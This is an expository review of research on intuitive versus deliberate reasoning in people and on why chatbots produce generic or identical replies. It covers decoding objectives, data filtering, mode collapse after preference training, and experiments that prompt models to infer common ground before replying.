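| Right | Wrong | Deliberation replaced a sound intuition |

To test exclusivity, researchers look at the correct final answers and ask how many were already correct at first. If *N* stands for the number of cases in each pattern, the share is

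$$\frac{N_{\text{right, right}}}{N_{\text{right, right}} + N_{\text{wrong, right}}}$$

Under strict exclusivity, a correct answer has to come from the second stage, so among people who end with the correct answer, the share who already had it at the first stage should be close to zero. De Neys reports that in studies using the bat-and-ball problem and other standard tasks, the share was above one half. The rest corrected a wrong first answer through deliberation. Experiments on moral choices and on cooperation show the same pattern. Because the share leaves out everyone who was wrong at the end, it does not mean that most people solve the bat-and-ball problem by intuition.

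Even people who give the tempting answer often show some sensitivity to the logical one. Researchers compare how people respond to a standard problem and to a version in which the tempting answer is also the logical one. If the large tray holds 11 red marbles instead of nine, for instance, it has both the greater number and the greater proportion. People who choose the large tray in both versions typically take longer and feel less confident when it is the wrong choice. This difference persists when a deadline or a memory task hinders deliberation, though De Neys acknowledges that it did not appear in some studies.

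A defender of exclusivity can reply that a quick participant might still deliberate within three seconds. De Neys concedes that no experiment can exclude this. Dual-process theory does not specify how much time deliberation needs or how heavy a memory load prevents it, so a defender can always say that the limits were too lenient. However, shorter deadlines and heavier loads have typically left the results unchanged, so hidden deliberation is a less likely explanation.

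### When statistics come to mind first

The people most likely to reason correctly may also have different intuitions. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues tested this in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), using a method based on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells another color. Reading is so automatic that the word interferes with naming the ink far more than the ink interferes with reading the word. The direction of interference therefore indicates which response comes more readily. The researchers included Evans, who had helped build the theory they were testing.

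In the second of two experiments, 224 Canadian students read about a person picked at random from a group of 1,000. They learned how many members belonged to each of two categories, such as 995 and 5, and read a description that fitted the stereotype of one category. They then saw a prompt to judge the person's likely category from either their beliefs about the world or the statistics. In half the problems, the description fitted the much smaller category, so the stereotype and the statistics pointed to different answers. Half the students had to answer within five seconds of the prompt.

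Thompson and colleagues divided the students into four groups by their combined scores on tests of intelligence, numeracy, reflection and open-minded thinking. When the description and the numbers conflicted, the lowest-scoring group did better when told to use beliefs, and the highest-scoring group did better when told to use statistics. In the highest group, the numbers interfered with judgments about the stereotype more than the reverse. Thompson and colleagues concluded that statistics may be more intuitive than stereotypes for these students. The deadline reduced average scores from 75 to 71 out of 100, but the pattern remained. The first experiment, in which 112 students judged arguments by logic or by belief, produced the same reversal between low and high scorers.

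These results suggest another explanation for the correlations that Stanovich and West reported between SAT scores and reasoning. Some able people may have had the right answer first, perhaps because they had practiced such problems until the reasoning became automatic. Stanovich and West took the correlations as a sign that able people are better at overriding a wrong first answer. Thompson and colleagues think both explanations may be true.

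The deadline result is weaker than it looks. The five seconds began only after students had spent about 15 seconds reading the parts of the problem, so some could have started to think before the prompt appeared. About 27 percent of answers in the timed group came too late, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. When they included the late answers, the pattern in that group narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

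The problems were also easy to judge at a glance, because more than 99 percent of the people were in one category. Thompson and colleagues would not necessarily expect intuitive answers of this kind on harder problems like the marble trays, which require comparing two ratios. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* reports that earlier studies with less extreme numbers, such as 700 and 300, reached inconsistent conclusions.

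### What critics of De Neys would keep

The journal published De Neys's article with commentaries, some of which defended part of exclusivity. In *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, Dewey (2023) distinguished between generating an answer and selecting it. Both "10 cents" and "5 cents" might occur to someone intuitively, while only deliberation leads that person to settle on 5 cents. Dewey proposed that psychologists classify answers as more likely to be selected by one kind of thinking or the other, and then check the classification. Without a classification, they could not compare the two kinds. For example, a researcher looking for the brain activity behind moral intuition must first decide which judgments were intuitive.

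The two-response experiment is also evidence about selection, because a person who answers "5 cents" within three seconds has selected that answer as well as generated it. Dewey accepts that this evidence shows psychologists are often wrong about which answers are intuitive, and so asks only for probabilities.

Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek (2023), in *Illusory intuitions*, raised a different objection: a person can reach the logical answer through a superficial shortcut, without grasping the logic. In the selection task, for example, when the rule contained a "not", people chose the right cards merely because the rule named them. Such shortcuts do not reliably lead to the logical answer, so Handley and colleagues reject the claim that intuition can routinely produce the answers credited to deliberation. Handley had earlier helped devise the conflicting-instructions method that Thompson and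 colleagues used, in which logic interfered with judgments of belief.

In *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, Feiman (2023) agreed with De Neys that exclusivity is wrong but criticized the experiments both sides rely on. When researchers set one process against another, they learn how much the first disturbs the second, but little about how the second works on its own. Feiman therefore argued that neither a failure under conflict nor the amount of interference shows what a person's intuition could do undisturbed.

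### Fast logical answers from people and machines

This dispute also affects the comparison between chatbots and people. Zhou and colleagues attributed generic replies to a missing System 2, but that explanation depends on System 1 being unable to produce better ones. If human intuition can be logical, a fast logical answer is not evidence of deliberation in either a person or a chatbot.

The objection from Handley and colleagues also applies to programs. A chatbot that instantly answers "5 cents" may have learned the answer from copies of the puzzle in its training text. Researchers can check for this by changing the prices or the wording, but a correct answer to the altered puzzle would not show whether the program had deliberated.

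If Osman and Kruglanski are right, people have one kind of reasoning process, which they use with more or less effort. The claim that chatbots lack a second kind that people have would then need rewording. A chatbot could still do too little processing before it replies, and researchers could test this by having it do more.

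## Why training on likely replies produces generic ones

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) gave an explanation of dull replies that doesn't rely on psychology. They blamed the models' objective, which is to maximize the probability of the reply given the message. "I don't know" is a possible answer to almost anything, so it gets some probability after every message. An informative answer fits few messages, and even then it shares the probability with many similar answers.

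When a network trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles was given the question "How old are you?", its top reply was "I don't know.", with an average log probability of −0.79. "I'm fine." came next at −1.06, and "Twenty-five." scored −1.64. The network could produce an age, but it ranked ages below stock phrases.

### Penalizing replies that fit everything

Li and colleagues proposed a different score for choosing among replies:

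$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}) - \lambda \log P(\text{reply})$$

The first term contains the probability of the reply after this message, and the usual method uses only this probability. *P*(reply) is the probability of the same reply when the message is unknown, and it is high for stock phrases. The researcher chooses λ (lambda), which controls how heavily the score penalizes common replies, with no penalty when λ is zero.

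Suppose someone writes that they have just adopted a greyhound. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability overall | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice." | 0.02 | 0.015 | −3.91 | −1.81 |
| "Did it use to race?" | 0.004 | 0.00001 | −5.52 | 0.24 |

With no penalty, the generic reply ranks first because it is five times as probable. With λ at 0.5, the program subtracts half the logarithm of each reply's general probability. The generic reply's score rises from −3.91 to −1.81 (subtracting half of log 0.015, or −2.10), and the specific reply's rises from −5.52 to 0.24 (subtracting half of log 0.00001, or −5.76), so the specific reply now ranks first. Given the message, "That's nice" is only 1.3 times as likely as it is in general, while the question about racing is 400 times as likely. When λ is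 1, the score is the logarithm of this ratio. Li and colleagues called their method maximum mutual information, after the measure of how much information two variables give about each other.

They also rewrote the score using Bayes' theorem. Without a term that is the same for every candidate reply, it becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}) + \lambda \log P(\text{message} \mid \text{reply})$$

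The second term is high when the message is easy to guess from the reply. "That's nice" could follow thousands of messages, while a question about racing suggests that the message mentioned something like a greyhound or a sports car.

Both versions of the new score needed a workaround. The first penalizes probable sentences, which include fluent ones as well as dull ones, so it allowed some ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest. The second version's last term can be calculated only for a complete reply, so the ordinary network first produced a long list of candidates, and a second network, trained to predict messages from replies, helped to rerank them. Li and colleagues trained the reply network in the usual way and used the new score only to choose its replies.

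For one set of tests, the researchers used 23 million exchanges posted on Twitter in the summer of 2012. For the other, they trained the networks on film subtitles, a noisy collection that doesn't record who is speaking, and tested them on film scripts, which name the speakers. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with human-written replies. The last column gives the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

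| Test | How the program chose its reply | BLEU | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Usual score, beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 |
| Twitter | Usual score, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.032 |
| Twitter | New score, first version | 4.86 | 0.033 |
| Twitter | New score, second version | 5.22 | 0.051 |
| Films | Usual score | 1.28 | 0.0056 |
| Films | New score, first version | 1.74 | 0.0184 |
| Films | New score, second version | 1.44 | 0.0103 |

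Human judges then compared replies to 1,000 Twitter messages, with five judges for each pair. The second version of the new score had small but statistically significant average advantages of 0.11 over the usual score with beam search and 0.08 over greedy search. Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer specific replies, so the result confirms that the replies were more specific but gives little evidence of whether people would enjoy them more. In a separate test, judges gave the new replies an average of 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but nobody rated the old replies on that scale.

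### Stock phrases in the data

Generic replies are also common in the conversations that models learn from. In the subtitle data, 0.45 percent of sentences contained the words "I don't know", which Li and colleagues considered a high rate for such varied material. But four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 percent of what the ordinary network trained on subtitles produced. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the network uses stock phrases more often than people do.

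A program that always picks the most probable reply can overuse a common phrase. Suppose 3 percent of people would answer a certain message with "I don't know", and the other 97 percent would divide equally among 97 specific replies. Each specific reply then has a probability of only 1 percent, so the program will output "I don't know" every time, although almost everyone would have given a specific reply.

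Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, removed the pairs that they held responsible from the training data. They identified generic replies by their entropy, which measures how widely a reply is spread over different messages:

$$H(\text{reply}) = -\sum_i p(m_i \mid \text{reply}) \log_2 p(m_i \mid \text{reply})$$

Here *p*(*m*ᵢ | reply) is the share of the reply's appearances that come after message *m*ᵢ. A reply that always follows the same message has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that follows eight messages equally often has an entropy of 3 bits. Csaky and colleagues also calculated the entropy of messages, because a question such as "What did you do today?" has so many answers that a network learns a kind of average of them.

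Csaky and colleagues worked mainly with DailyDialog, a collection of 13,000 everyday conversations. They removed every pair in which either the message or the reply had an entropy above 1 bit, which was about 12 percent of the data. Networks trained on the rest gave more diverse replies, even though the data still lacked the common ground that Zhou and colleagues found missing from such collections. It is less certain that people would find the replies better, because the team judged quality with 17 automatic measures and left extensive human evaluation for later.

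*Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* (2022) uses the same measure to produce generic replies on purpose. It describes training one network on the half of the data with the highest reply entropy, then using that network's generic replies as examples of what the main model should avoid. In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) added overconfidence to the list of causes and suggested penalizing it during training.

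### Searching for the most probable reply

If the most probable reply is often dull, searching for it more thoroughly will make a chatbot duller. In Li and colleagues' Twitter test, beam search produced less varied replies than greedy search, which often misses the most probable sentence. Csaky and colleagues also found that greedy search did better than beam search on all their measures. To avoid dull replies, Roller and colleagues set a minimum reply length, which blocks the shortest stock phrases. Li and colleagues acknowledged that random sampling would also add variety, but thought it better to find the right way to score replies than to add randomness to the wrong one.

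These methods make replies more specific or varied without an added inference step, as with Meena's answers about the ocean. A dull reply is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot doesn't deliberate, and anyone testing such a step has to use the same decoding with and without it.

A defender of the reflex claim can still object that specific replies are not always good. When a Twitter user mentioned a song played at their parents' wedding, the ordinary program answered "I have no idea what you're talking about", and the reranked one asked "How old are they??", which resembles the curious question a person asked in Zhou and colleagues' medicine example. But when a film character said "I'm losing my grip", the new score selected "I'm the only one in the world." This is less generic than the old reply, but it doesn't address the speaker's trouble.

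### From dull replies to identical ones

Most modern chat models go through preference training, which teaches them to produce output that people rate highly. Studies from 2025 and 2026 focus less on "I don't know" than on a different fault, which is that models keep giving the same answer. "Time is a river" is a specific reply to a request for a metaphor about time, and Li and colleagues' score would barely penalize it, but it becomes tiresome if every model gives it to every user.

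For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests of the kind users send to chatbots, and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. To compare replies, they used a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and scored the similarity of two texts on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

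In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas already had a similarity score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra sameness remains, but nobody can tell how unusual it is without human answers to the same requests. When they collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5 percent used a river, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

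In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided the problem of measuring similarity by asking 105 models for single words, such as the name of a tree. Oak made up 95 percent of the models' answers, while 31 percent of people in an older survey named it first. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of people's. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only their first. It still provides the human baseline that the study of longer replies lacked.

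### Where the sameness comes from

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the sameness to the raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the reply, then, leaving out a noise term, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The first term is the reply's real quality. The second contains the reply's probability under the base model, which has been trained only to predict text, and α is the strength of the raters' bias. Using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters did favor typical text.

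Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the model close to the base model. Under these assumptions, training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If the power is 3, three equally good jokes with base probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent end up at 78, 17 and 5 percent, the same as if the temperature were lowered to one third. The raters' bias adds credit for replies that are typical of the prompt, which works against the aim of Li and colleagues, who subtracted credit for replies that are common everywhere.

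Other explanations concern the training method. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that the penalty used in training gives majority opinions too much weight. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that maximizes its average reward will naturally settle on a few outputs.

If preference training were the whole cause, models should show little sameness before it, but the evidence conflicts. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) collected ten answers to each of a set of factual questions and measured the share of questions on which all ten amounted to the same answer. The share was 1.0 percent for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5 percent for the finished model. In another model, which Liu could test after each training stage, the share rose from zero to 1.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning,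 in which a model imitates example answers, and to 4.0 percent after preference training. Liu therefore blames the preference stage, though 4 percent is a small effect.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that replies to open-ended requests were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and that later training stages made them only slightly more so. They then fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. None of the examples contained a metaphor about time, but the model still favored certain ones. When they added an example comparing time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river, and it took five to seven copies of the example to establish the sandwich comparison. Even without fine-tuning, the base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers when the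 prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help."

Parikh's results support Fortier and colleagues. Base models already ranked the answer most popular with the 105 chat models above its main rivals in 56 to 68 percent of categories, against 17 percent by chance, and supervised fine-tuning moved models furthest toward the popular answers. How much diversity is lost at each stage also depends on the training examples. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of the Olmo 3 model. The version trained on written reasoning from only two other models lost 62 percent of its diversity of meaning during supervised fine-tuning. The version trained on more varied examples lost 38 percent at that stage, then another 23 percent of the original amount in preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*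 (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also leave a model's output too varied, depending on the model and the data.

The source of a model's generic replies is sometimes easy to identify. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

These studies suggest that base models already favor certain answers and that later training makes models settle on them. A favorite can be a relatively uncommon word. When Parikh asked the models to "pick a word", 46 percent of their answers were "serendipity", which ranked 113th in everyday frequency among the 122 words they gave. Li and colleagues' explanation, that models produce common phrases because those phrases fit everything, therefore accounts for "I don't know" much better than for "serendipity".

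### Asking for more answers and adding reasoning

Users can recover some of the variety by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues asked models for one answer at a time, for one answer after step-by-step thinking, for five answers at once, and for five answers with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the average diversity of the results, on a scale where 100 is the maximum:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
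|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer after step-by-step thinking | 12.2 | 23.2 | 39.9 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for five answers produced most of the gain, and asking for probabilities added a little more. Step-by-step thinking made jokes noticeably more varied but hardly affected poems and stories.

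Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by taking the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning and making it answer directly. It made more mistakes, especially on geometry and programming problems, but the diversity of its final answers barely changed on most tasks. Its stories became slightly more varied. They concluded that its answers were similar because of what the model had learned in training, whether or not it reasoned first.

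Parikh compared 25 models with reasoning on and off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. On average, other models were about one and a half times as likely to give a model's answer with reasoning as its answer without. Naming a tree is very different from conversation, but a lack of reasoning cannot explain conventional answers if reasoning makes them more conventional.

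## The experiment that asked models to infer before replying

In the tests by Parikh and by Karouzos and colleagues, models could reason about anything before they answered. Zhou and colleagues found that chatbots lacked a narrower step, inferring what the other speaker feels, knows or has been through. Their 2022 experiment followed one that Pei Zhou worked on as an intern at Amazon, in which a chatbot wrote down a piece of common sense before each reply.

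### Writing down a fact first

When someone says "I need to buy some flowers for my wife," a helpful listener might suggest red roses. The suggestion depends on the unstated knowledge that a rose is a flower and a symbol of love. In *Think Before You Speak*, Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) trained a model to write out such knowledge before replying. They took the knowledge from ConceptNet, a database that stores everyday facts as two concepts and a relation, such as "rose", "type of" and "flower".

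Recorded conversations don't include such facts, so the team worked backward from the replies. A program picked out the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each turn, looked up the ConceptNet facts that contained them, and kept a fact if its other concept appeared in the next turn. It found facts for about a third of 159,000 training examples. The researchers turned each fact into a question and answer, and placed the pair between the message and the reply. A single network learned from these examples to predict the fact from the conversation, and the reply from the conversation and the fact together. In use, the network received only the conversation and had to write both the fact and the reply.

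For comparison, the team trained the same base model, DialoGPT, on all 159,000 examples without facts. Raters compared the two models' replies in 300 test conversations. They found the fact-writing model's replies more informative, more specific and more consistent with common sense, but not more grammatical, coherent or engaging. In a separate test, raters gave the fact-writing model an average of 7.3 out of 10 and the other model 5.9, although they agreed less on these scores.

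Raters judged about 85 percent of the facts sensible and relevant, and found that the model used 77 percent of them in its replies. When the researchers substituted a fact from an unrelated conversation, the replies became significantly worse on four criteria, so they depended on what the model had written. This doesn't prove that good facts improve replies, because a bad fact will worsen the replies of any model that has learned to rely on facts.

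Many of the facts were simple links between words. When a speaker was moving to another state for a new job, the model wrote that pay is related to a job, and asked "Will they pay you a lot?" It did worse with a hunter who had seen something moving in the woods and grabbed a gun, writing that "move is related to change" and replying, "Did you change your mind?" Going from one word to a related word is association, so writing down an intermediate step does not by itself make a program's processing deliberate. The team acknowledged that ConceptNet's narrow range of facts limited the model, and that the model produced a fact before every reply, even when it didn't need one.

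### From history to common ground to reply

*Reflect, Not Reflex* kept the step between dialogue history and reply but used inferences about people instead of facts about words. The same history can lead to many replies because people infer different things from it. People establish common ground before they reply, while ordinary training teaches models to go straight from history to reply.

The two routes are closer than they sound. If *h* is the history, *g* is one of the inferences a person might draw from it, and *r* is a reply, then the rules of probability give

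$$P(r \mid h) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid h)\,P(r \mid h, g)$$

Ordinary training teaches a model the left side of the equation. The right side describes a person who draws an inference and then replies based on it, with the probabilities summed over all the inferences that person might draw. Since the two sides are equal, a model that had learned the left side perfectly would produce the same range of replies as people do, without stating an inference. The argument for a missing step is therefore that training that includes the inferences should teach a model more than training on replies alone.

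The formula also suggests why an inference might make replies less generic. Suppose that five inferences about a speaker are equally likely. Given any one of them, "That's great" has a probability of 20 percent, and a specific reply that fits only that inference has a probability of 30 percent. Averaged over all five, "That's great" still has a probability of 20 percent, but each specific reply has only 6 percent. A program that picks the most probable reply will choose "That's great." If it first settles on one inference, it will choose the specific reply, which has 30 percent. This would work even if the program chose the inference at random, so a gain in specificity does not require deliberation.

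Zhou and colleagues define common ground as a list of inferences, each a question and an answer, that one participant makes to approximate what the other may also believe. This is narrower than the usual meaning. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) describes it as a property of sets of people, not of individuals. If Ken and Maggy both expect to meet at the British Museum at noon, their plan becomes common ground only when each also thinks that they both believe this. People often have to check this. When Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car, she first repeats, "Have a car?" and answers only after he confirms that this is what he meant.

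İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), writing about AI agents in *Dialogue is the Plan*, say that on many accounts of dialogue, information becomes common ground when one person presents it openly and another shows signs of having taken it up, so one agent's private inference is not enough. By this standard, the inferences in the 2022 study are guesses about common ground. Zhou and colleagues list this as their first limitation, and write that a truer record would require asking both speakers the same questions during the conversation and comparing their answers. Their second limitation is that they did not model what a person wants to achieve with a reply, such as building an emotional connection.

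### Five questions about 600 conversations

The team needed conversations about ordinary events from which people could infer a good deal, so they took 600 from a collection that Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) describe in *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation*. Each conversation was written by a crowdworker, someone paid to do small tasks online. The worker received a short description of an event, such as an employee getting a raise, and wrote both sides of a conversation about it between two friends, four to six turns long. For each conversation, the 2022 team chose the turn closest in meaning to the original event and collected new replies to it. They avoided turns such as "Thank you!", which leave little to infer.

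In the first stage, a worker imagined being the person about to reply and answered five questions: how the worker would describe the speaker, what might have happened before, what might happen after, what the speaker was feeling, and what the person replying was feeling. The researchers wanted inferences that would help with a reply, and told workers that "spaghetti is a type of food" would not. This requirement ruled out much of what the model in *Think Before You Speak* had produced. Workers also could not repeat what a speaker had already said. In one sample conversation, Jordan got an A on an exam everyone else had failed. "Jordan needs to have studied hard" was a good answer to the question about the past, while "Jordan aced the exam" was a bad one because Jordan had just said so.

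In the second stage, three other workers each wrote a reply based on each inference. With five inferences for each of 600 conversations, this produced about 9,000 replies. The instructions discouraged workers from merely restating the inference. If the inference was that a roommate was kind, "Aren't you the best roommate!" was better than "You are so kind!", which was too direct. The workers in the first stage had not seen any of these replies, so their inferences could not be after-the-fact explanations of a reply, as the ConceptNet facts had been.

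The workers in the second stage found about 200 of the 3,000 inferences implausible. When the researchers checked 500 of the new replies themselves, they judged that 93 percent continued the conversation sensibly and 89 percent followed the inference.

### The patient who forgot his medicine

In the conversation about the forgetful patient, the caller is apparently a nurse, and the original reply was "You're a great nurse!" The table shows the five inferences that people wrote, the replies that other people based on them, and the replies GPT-3 gave when its prompt contained only the question. Most of the replies are summarized.

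| Question | A person's inference | A person's reply | GPT-3's reply, given the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the nurse like? | Kind, patient and persistent | Praises the nurse's determination and says few doctors would take the time | "You are amazing! I could never do that job." |
| What happened before? | The nurse noticed that the patient wasn't getting better | Asks what gave the missed doses away, perhaps leftover pills or a poor checkup | Praises the nurse for taking the initiative |
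| What will happen after? | The nurse will ask a family member to help | Asks whether the nurse can keep this up or will find someone close to the patient | Praises the nurse's dedication and hopes for a raise |
| What is the nurse feeling? | Satisfied, successful and determined | Says the nurse must feel confident and goes above and beyond | Says it's great that the patient's health is improving |
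| What is the other person feeling? | Impressed and optimistic | Expresses amazement and confidence that the patient will recover | Is glad for the patient, but says it's a lot of work for the nurse |

Three of the five human replies still praise the nurse, but at greater length. The other two ask questions based on what happened before and what may happen next. Only the nurse can answer them, and an answer would turn a guess into something both people know. Such questions are grounding acts, which build or check common ground.

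None of GPT-3's replies in the table contains a question. The reply wishing for a raise is about the future, like the question in its prompt, but the reply to the question about the past mentions nothing from before the phone calls. When the prompt had no question, three of GPT-3's five replies called the nurse a great nurse, a true caregiver or a good doctor. Another suggested giving the patient his phone back once he stopped forgetting, which was specific but made little sense.

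### How much better the replies were

Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as good only if it was sensible, specific and interesting, because a reply can be specific and still absurd. Three raters judged each reply on each criterion, and the majority decided. They compared human replies for 300 conversations and evaluated 250 replies from each model. In the table, "about" marks shares calculated from the relative gains and gaps they reported.

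| Source of the replies | Met all three criteria |
|---|---|
| People, in the original conversations | 49% |
| People, given an inference | 58% |
| GPT-3, given only the conversation | about 42% |
| GPT-3, given an inference question | 54% |
| GPT-3, given the question and a person's answer | about 63% |
| BlenderBot, as released | about 38% |
| BlenderBot, trained on the new replies | about 48% |

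The study's headline figures are larger than these differences because they are relative. People given an inference produced "18%" more good replies, which is the increase of 9 percentage points divided by the original 49. The "30%" improvement in GPT-3 is also relative:

$$\frac{58-49}{49} \approx 0.18 \qquad\qquad \frac{54-42}{42} \approx 0.29$$

The question raised GPT-3's share of good replies by about 12 percentage points, from roughly 105 in 250 to 135. A rise of 30 points would mean that GPT-3 started at only 24 percent. Zhou and colleagues also put GPT-3 38 percent behind the people who were given inferences, which fits a starting share of 42 percent, since 58 is 38 percent more than 42.

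With samples of this size, some of the differences could be due to chance. The margin of error for the difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, from samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ replies is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

This gives an improvement of 12 points plus or minus 9 for GPT-3, and 9 plus or minus 8 for people. Both improvements are probably real but could be small. GPT-3's margin should be wider, because its replies came in groups of five from the same conversation and were not independent. Zhou and colleagues also write that GPT-3 with a question surpassed the original human replies, 54 to 49 percent. That 5-point lead has a margin of error of 8 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

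The original writers had to invent a whole conversation alone, for about $10 an hour, while the writers in the 2022 study worked on one reply at a time, received detailed feedback, and earned more than $15 an hour on average. The 2022 instructions also asked for creative replies that would make the conversation enjoyable, which is close to what the raters were looking for. Any of these differences could have improved the replies. To isolate the effect of the inferences, the researchers would have needed a group with the same pay and instructions but no inferences.

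Zhou and colleagues report that the new replies gained 20 percent in specificity and 13 percent in interest but lost 4 percent in sensibleness. The researchers suggest that writers may have had trouble fitting a stranger's inference into the conversation.

### What else differed between the prompts

The researchers gave both versions of GPT-3 three sample conversations with replies before the one to continue. In the second version, they inserted a line before each reply that began "Think about this when responding" and gave one of the five questions. They say the first version's samples came from existing data and the second's from their new data, but the two prompts they print have the same first sample, including its reply. If some of the other samples differed, better samples in the second version could account for part of the improvement.

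The researchers also chose the replies differently. For GPT-3 without a question, they took the five most probable replies from beam search, which tends to produce bland replies that resemble one another. With a question, they took one reply for each of the five questions, so the replies were bound to be more varied because they came from five different prompts. Five replies sampled at random without a question would have been a fairer comparison.

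Other results suggest that the content of the prompt also mattered. GPT-3 did better than people when asked what had happened before, what might happen next or what the speaker was feeling, but worse when asked to describe the speaker. A difference in decoding alone would not explain why some questions worked better than others. But if the 250 replies were split evenly, each question had only 50, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

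The result with human answers is more convincing. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a person's answer as well as the question, the share of good replies rose from 54 to 63 percent, a relative increase of 16.7 percent, and the replies were 15 percent more specific. Both sets of prompts contained the same questions, so the added information about the situation probably made the difference. This shows that GPT-3 could use an inference a person had made, but not whether it could make a good one itself.

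### The model that did write inferences

BlenderBot was the only model in the study that wrote out an inference before replying. The researchers used a version with 440 million parameters, far smaller than GPT-3. They first trained it further to imitate the human replies in part of their new data, using only the conversations and replies, with no separate inference step. This increased its share of good replies by 26 percent and made its replies almost 50 percent more specific.

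They then trained another copy to take a conversation and one of the five questions, answer the question, and then write the reply. This is much closer to the route from history to common ground to reply, but it brought no significant further improvement. On its project page, the university's INK Lab nevertheless credits common ground with 30 percent gains in both BlenderBot and GPT-3. For BlenderBot, the gain came from training on the new replies, which people had based on inferences, not from having the model make inferences.

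Zhou and colleagues speculate that a model's size affects how much it benefits from inferences, and leave the question for later work. Size could matter because a small model may write poor inferences, and a poor inference can spoil the reply, as the substituted facts did in *Think Before You Speak*. But the model in that study was a medium-sized version of DialoGPT, also far smaller than GPT-3, and its replies improved when it wrote facts first.

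The amount of training could explain the difference. The DialoGPT model was trained on 57,000 examples with facts, while BlenderBot was trained on 60 percent of a set of about 9,000 replies. BlenderBot may also have already gained most of the benefit of the inferences from the first round of training. People had used an inference to write every reply in the new data, so a model trained on those replies could pick up the results of inferring without the inferences themselves, as the formula for the two routes allows.

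### Whether the question made GPT-3 deliberate

GPT-3 was as reflexive with the added question as without it, by Zhou and colleagues' definition. It read one more line and then began its reply, still using one forward pass for each token. In early trials, GPT-3 had tended to answer the question instead of replying to the speaker. The researchers reworded the prompt to prevent this, which also removed the written inference that would have made the process more like deliberation.

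Jay Pujara, one of the researchers, explained the aim to Anderson in *Choose Your Own Adventure*, an article for their institute. Pujara said models should have "some internal thinking" and should not respond blindly, and added that researchers had yet to work out how to use what models think to improve how they act. GPT-3 may have drawn an inference somewhere in its layers after reading the question, but the quality of its replies cannot show whether it did.

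The experiment provides more evidence about another possibility, that GPT-3 could already give better replies but needed something to prompt them. A question about the speaker's feelings contains no information about those feelings, so GPT-3 must already have had whatever it used to produce a more fitting reply. BlenderBot received the same prompting and also wrote an inference, but it did not improve further.

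The comparison with System 2 also assumes that people deliberate to establish common ground. Pickering and Garrod (2004) argue in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* that this process is mostly automatic. They discuss a game in which two players in separate rooms told each other their positions in a maze. Some pairs spoke of shapes, such as an upside-down T, and others of paths and distances, but the players in each pair came to picture the maze in the same way. Pickering and Garrod attribute this to priming, in which hearing a word or an idea makes it easier to use. In their account, people need to model each other's minds only when priming and simple repairs fail.

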